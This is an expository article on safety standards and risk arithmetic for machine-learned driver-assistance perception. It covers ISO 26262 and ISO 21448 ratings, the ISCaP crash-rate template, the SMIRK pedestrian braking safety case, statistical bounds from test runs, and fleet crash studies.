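ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). These ratings give either QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality processes are enough, or an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development. The standard presents this as a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

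Suppose adaptive cruise control fails to slow a car for the end of a motorway queue. A collision at 100 km/h can kill, so the severity is S3. Many drivers meet such a queue about once a month, which suggests E3. The rating then depends only on controllability, which the standard's guidance defines by the share of drivers who can usually avoid harm.

| Assumption about drivers | Controllability | Rating |
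|---|---|---|
| Practically everyone avoids the crash | C0 | QM |
| At least 99 percent avoid it | C1 | A |
| 90 to 99 percent avoid it | C2 | B |
| Fewer than 90 percent avoid it | C3 | C |

The car is the same in every row. An engineer who pictures an attentive driver with a clear view of the queue will choose C1. An engineer who has read about the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, in which neither driver braked or steered, may choose C3. Those two crashes don't establish how common such drivers are, but they show that the rating of a hands-free system can't simply assume an attentive driver.

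A difference of one step in the rating can also mean a tenfold difference in crashes. If 99 percent of drivers avoid the crash, 1,000 missed queues lead to 10 crashes. If 90 percent do, they lead to 100.

These letters apply only to faults. A queue that the network misses falls under ISO 21448, which has no letters. That standard calls for an assessment of the residual risk if both severity and controllability are above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues wrote their paper because engineers often assume that a component rated QM is irrelevant to safety, and then skip that assessment.

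Their example is a hands-free system that works only on motorways. The software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the driver hands-free mode. They rate the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6, or QM. They justify the QM rating by saying that the driver is responsible for activating the system only where it is safe. With C3, the same hazard would be rated A. Under ISO 21448, it needs further assessment either way.

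Abbaspour and colleagues then assume, without calculating it, that the residual risk is too high. Their example therefore shows why such a component needs an assessment, but not how dangerous it is. They next turn the hazard into numerical requirements, which show how easily such numbers conflict. The software must judge correctly at least 99 percent of the time whether the car is on a suitable road, make no more than one false judgement in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. At that rate it makes 180,000 judgements in ten hours, and an accuracy of 99 percent would allow 1,800 of them to be false.

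At 100 km/h, even the stricter half of the requirement, one false judgement in ten hours, allows one per 1,000 kilometres. The paper's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one false judgement in a thousand may lead to such an event. The rest of the safety case would have to account for that factor of a thousand, and part of it would probably come from the driver again.

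### Do the older standards fit learned software?

Mirzarazi and colleagues argue that the older automotive standards do not fit learned systems. The methods in ISO 26262, for example, suit software in which an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but a network has no line of code for recognising a trailer. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, agree that conventional safety standards do not fully apply to machine learning.

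Abrecht and colleagues, writing about automated driving, find ISO 21448 quite usable because its chain from triggering condition to hazardous behaviour does not depend on how engineers produced the software. Each of their fourteen safety concerns fits into that chain as a possible source of a functional insufficiency. They also note that unknown situations pose a risk to any automated driving system, with or without a neural network, and that the standard already covers them. Clause 11 requires manufacturers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use to check the original estimate and find new risks.

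These two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, since one is mostly about methods of development and the other about the structure of an argument. An argument's structure can require evidence about rare objects without specifying how much is needed. Willers and colleagues left open the harder problem of how to decide when a safety case has covered a concern sufficiently, and ISO 21448 does not solve it either.

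It also excludes deliberate attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore propose to analyse hazards and threats together, using ISO 26262 for hazards and the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 for threats. Both analyses start from the same description of the system and the same five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing demands, opacity, implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. To judge likelihood, the hazard analysis estimates how often a dangerous situation occurs, while the threat analysis estimates how feasible it is for someone to create one.

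In one of their threats, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network classify the road as empty. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium and the resulting risk as high. No amount of ordinary driving would show how likely this attack is, because an attacker chooses the rare input on purpose. They rate implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, as a fairly low safety risk but a greater security risk, because an attacker can provoke them.

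These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they do not account for a supervising driver. In a driver-assistance system, the sticker would be just as effective against the network, but a driver who is watching the road would still see the vehicle.

### From a missed frame to a crash rate

A safety case for a whole vehicle might claim a maximum number of crashes per million miles, while the evidence about its network is a detection rate per image. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, developed a template for connecting the two, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It divides crashes caused by perception errors into types of dangerous situation and gives each type $i$ a share of the total:

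$$P(\text{crash}) \le \gamma_{\text{res}} + \sum_i e_i\,m_i\,c_i$$

Here $e_i$ is how often the situation occurs, $m_i$ is the probability that the system dangerously misperceives it, and $c_i$ is the probability that a crash follows. The term $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ covers every unlisted situation.

Salay and colleagues analyse one situation, in which an automated vehicle approaches a stopped car. Salvi and colleagues later reused this example. The vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h and uses a lidar detector that runs at 10 frames a second. The approach lasts up to 55 frames, and a crash requires the detector to miss the car in at least 14 of them.

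The risk estimate uses the miss rate per frame from the KITTI dataset and separately treats crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres. The upper limit allows for sampling error at 99 percent confidence.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit for the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
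| Upper limit for the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by these shares gives $m = 0.0001$. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres, which makes $e = 0.0022$ per frame, and cautiously set $c$ to 1. The result is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ crashes per frame. The vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so this equals about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower.

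Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of this limit, although the detector missed fewer cars there than in ordinary scenes. The limit is high because there were only 67 crowded frames, with three misses among them. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the total would fall to about a ninth of its current value. The team can therefore use the template in planning to see that more test images of crowded scenes would lower the limit more than a better detector would.

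Three misses are also too few for the sampling-error formula that Salay and colleagues use. Calculated exactly, the upper limit for the miss rate in crowded scenes is about 15 percent instead of 11, and this change alone raises the final result more than tenfold.

A more basic weakness is the assumption that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues concede is false for unusual cars. If one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises, the probability of a dangerous run of misses is at least 0.001, ten times their limit for all cars together.

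The example does not specify $\gamma_{\text{res}}$. As a possible basis for it, Salay and colleagues mention a list of typical pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes of light vehicles in the United States, leaving 0.6 percent uncovered. Human drivers caused those crashes, so the list may be a poor guide to the mistakes of a network, which might, for example, brake for the shadow of a bridge when people rarely would.

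### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Manufacturers seldom publish their safety cases, but Borg and colleagues published the complete code, data and safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes six stages and 34 documents, from the safety requirements to a log of erroneous behaviour.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. Simple rules then check whether the result is physically possible. The car brakes, with full force, only if the detection passes both checks.

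The main claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain, the conditions for which the system is designed. These conditions are deliberately narrow and cover only a rural road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. This assumes that the requirements themselves are right, which a separate hazard analysis has to support.

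That analysis relies on the driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues therefore consider a miss highly controllable, but they consider needless braking almost uncontrollable. The requirements fit this view, allowing misses in up to 7 percent of images but false positives in only 0.1 percent.

Engineers from a company that had not worked on the network ran the final verification on simulated people and shapes that had not been used in development. The table shows the main requirements and results as percentages of images, except in the last row.

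| Requirement | Limit | Internal test: detector alone | Internal test: with unfamiliarity check | Verification: detector alone | Verification: with unfamiliarity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.012 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
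| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1 or 3 (see below) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives in both tests, although the developers had chosen its confidence threshold to meet that limit. They had tuned the threshold on images whose only other objects were cylinders, but the tests contained cones, spheres and pyramids. The unfamiliarity check brought the false positives below the limit.

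In the internal test, this removed only 20 correct detections. In the verification, it removed 2,762, all within 50 metres of the car, along with 307 false positives. Some of those false positives were detections of real children whose boxes matched the labels poorly, so braking for them would have been right.

Of the 2,762 lost detections, 2,546 were of the only man in the verification data, a construction worker. His appearance probably differed most from the people in the training images, which would explain why a check intended to reject unfamiliar objects rejected him. With the check switched on, he fared worse than the children within the 80 metres that matter. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, which is true of the detector without the check.

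SMIRK's designers also made such a rejection permanent, so the object remains an anomaly whatever later images show. Trackers normally compensate for a single bad frame, but here a bad frame before braking begins can prevent the braking altogether.

The last row of the table casts doubt on Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets every requirement. As first written, the requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of sequences, but in the results section they apply a limit of 3 percent without explaining the change. The verified system reached 2.3 percent, which meets the 3 percent limit but not the original one.

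The project also tested the whole system in simulated encounters. The chosen parameters allowed 2,430 combinations with a pedestrian. The team ran 25 of these, which together covered every pair of values. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It ignored the simple shapes in all 13 tests that used them. Every test passed again when the team slightly altered the values.

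The two collisions count as passes because the test required only that braking begin. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3 m/s over about 15 metres. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting them. Braking as hard as in the first case would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 12 m/s, so something after the detection seems to have delayed the brakes.

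Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the network was exposed to very few kinds of harmless object. All pedestrians share one radar signature, and all shapes share another, simpler one. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the information on who had contributed what, which makes the evidence harder to judge.

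The safety case is still valuable because outsiders can check it. A summary stating that the system had passed would not show any of the problems with the construction worker or the changed limit.

### What a run of passes proves

SMIRK began braking in 25 out of 25 tests, but this does not mean that it always will. If the true probability of failure is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives such a run a 5 percent chance is the 95 percent upper limit:

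$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 25 passes, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 11 percent on the failure rate. A system that failed to brake for one pedestrian in ten would still have a 7 percent chance of passing all 25 tests. If all 1,000 tests in a longer series pass, the limit is 0.3 percent, and one failure in 1,000 tests would raise it to about 0.47 percent.

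The same rule applies to distance. To show with 95 percent confidence that there is less than one undesired event per million kilometres, a manufacturer has to drive three million kilometres without one. A hundred test cars averaging 50 km/h would each have to drive for 600 hours.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If 1,000 tests consist of 100 situations repeated ten times each, and the repeats always give the same result, they count as 100 tests and the limit is 3 percent. SMIRK's 25 repeats with slightly altered values therefore add less evidence than 25 new situations would.

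The limit also applies only to situations like those tested, in the same proportions. Engineers who choose tests to cover every pair of parameter values don't get a random sample of traffic, so their 3/n applies to the road only if they weight the results by how often each situation occurs there.

### Unknown situations and new software

Let $u$ be the share of real situations that the test sample did not represent. In the worst case, the system fails in all of them, so its overall probability of failure is at most

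$$(1-u)\,\frac{3}{n} + u$$

With 1,000 passed tests and 1 percent of situations unknown, the estimated remaining risk is 1.3 percent. A million passed tests would reduce it only to 1.0 percent. Once the known situations are well tested, looking for new ones is more useful than repeating the same tests.

The Good–Turing method estimates $u$, the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind, from recorded drives. This chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of situations recorded. If 1,000 recorded situations include ten kinds that occurred only once, $u$ is about 1 percent. But the result depends on how people divide situations into kinds, and a network can fail on a difference that they didn't think worth recording, such as a construction worker's clothes.

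Field monitoring, which clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires, can reduce $u$ over time. It tends to find false alarms sooner than misses, which often leave no record.

After a software update, the calculation may no longer hold, because the 1,000 passes came from testing the old version. Retraining can change the network's output for any image, including images it used to classify correctly. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval before a modified AI system goes back into operation.

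Rerunning the same 1,000 tests is a sensible way to find old failures that have returned. But if the developers used those tests to decide what to change, the tests are no longer a fair sample, and passing them all is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in new situations. Fresh tests avoid this problem but cost more.

Engineers can keep some of the old evidence by comparing the two versions. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two behave differently:

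$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + P(\text{different behaviour})$$

Suppose the old version passed all of its 1,000 tests, and both versions then make the same braking decision in 3,000 fresh recorded situations. With 95 percent confidence for each limit, the old version fails in at most 0.3 percent of such situations, and the two versions differ in at most 0.1 percent. The new version therefore fails in at most 0.4 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence. The comparison takes little work because the recordings need no labels. It is of little use after a major retraining, because the versions will often differ and someone has to check which was right.

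A well-structured safety case also limits the work of replacing a detector. In ISCaP, a new detector directly changes only the miss rates per frame, and Salay and colleagues note that engineers can automatically recalculate everything above those rates in the argument. How often the vehicle meets a stopped car stays the same. Engineers still have to recheck the assumption that misses are independent, because a new network may miss objects in fewer frames but in longer runs. They also have to retest any separate monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues' simulation showed.

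### Fewer crashes on average

Fleet studies avoid many of these difficulties by counting real crashes. The largest come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and the research organisation MITRE analyses them. Its 2025 study matched tens of millions of vehicles with police crash reports. Emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in cars from 2021 to 2023. Braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only 9 percent.

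Lane support has a smaller effect than emergency braking. An earlier PARTS study, from 2022, found that it reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes by less than a tenth. Drivers who find the steering annoying can switch lane support off, which may explain part of the difference. IIHS has found little evidence that systems combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control add any benefit beyond that of the crash avoidance features in the same cars.

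The halving of front-to-rear crashes is strong evidence that emergency braking is worth having, and no benchmark or simulation could provide such evidence. But an average can hide a situation in which the system never works. Suppose 1,000 crashes would happen without the system, and 10 of them involve a stationary vehicle on a dark motorway. If the system prevents half of the other 990 but none of these 10, it prevents 495 crashes, or 49.5 percent. If it also prevented half of these 10, it would prevent 500, or 50 percent. A fleet study could hardly detect the difference.

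Breaking results down by driving conditions can reveal gaps in protection that an overall figure does not show. IIHS found in 2022 that emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27 percent overall, but found no reduction on unlit roads at night.

Fleet studies also report only a net effect. A reduction from 1,000 crashes to 500 could mean that the system prevented 500 and caused none, or that it prevented 520 and caused 20. By the time enough crashes have happened for a study, manufacturers have often replaced the networks involved. The figures also don't show whether the improvement since 2015 comes from better classifiers, better radars or earlier braking.

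Whether 20 new crashes are acceptable in exchange for 520 prevented ones depends on the principle the manufacturer applies. Abbaspour and colleagues list several that ISO 21448 recognises. One is a positive risk balance, which requires the benefit to outweigh the new risk, and the system meets it easily. Another requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. If an affordable software change would prevent 15 of the 20 new crashes, the system fails this requirement until the manufacturer makes the change, however many other crashes it prevents.
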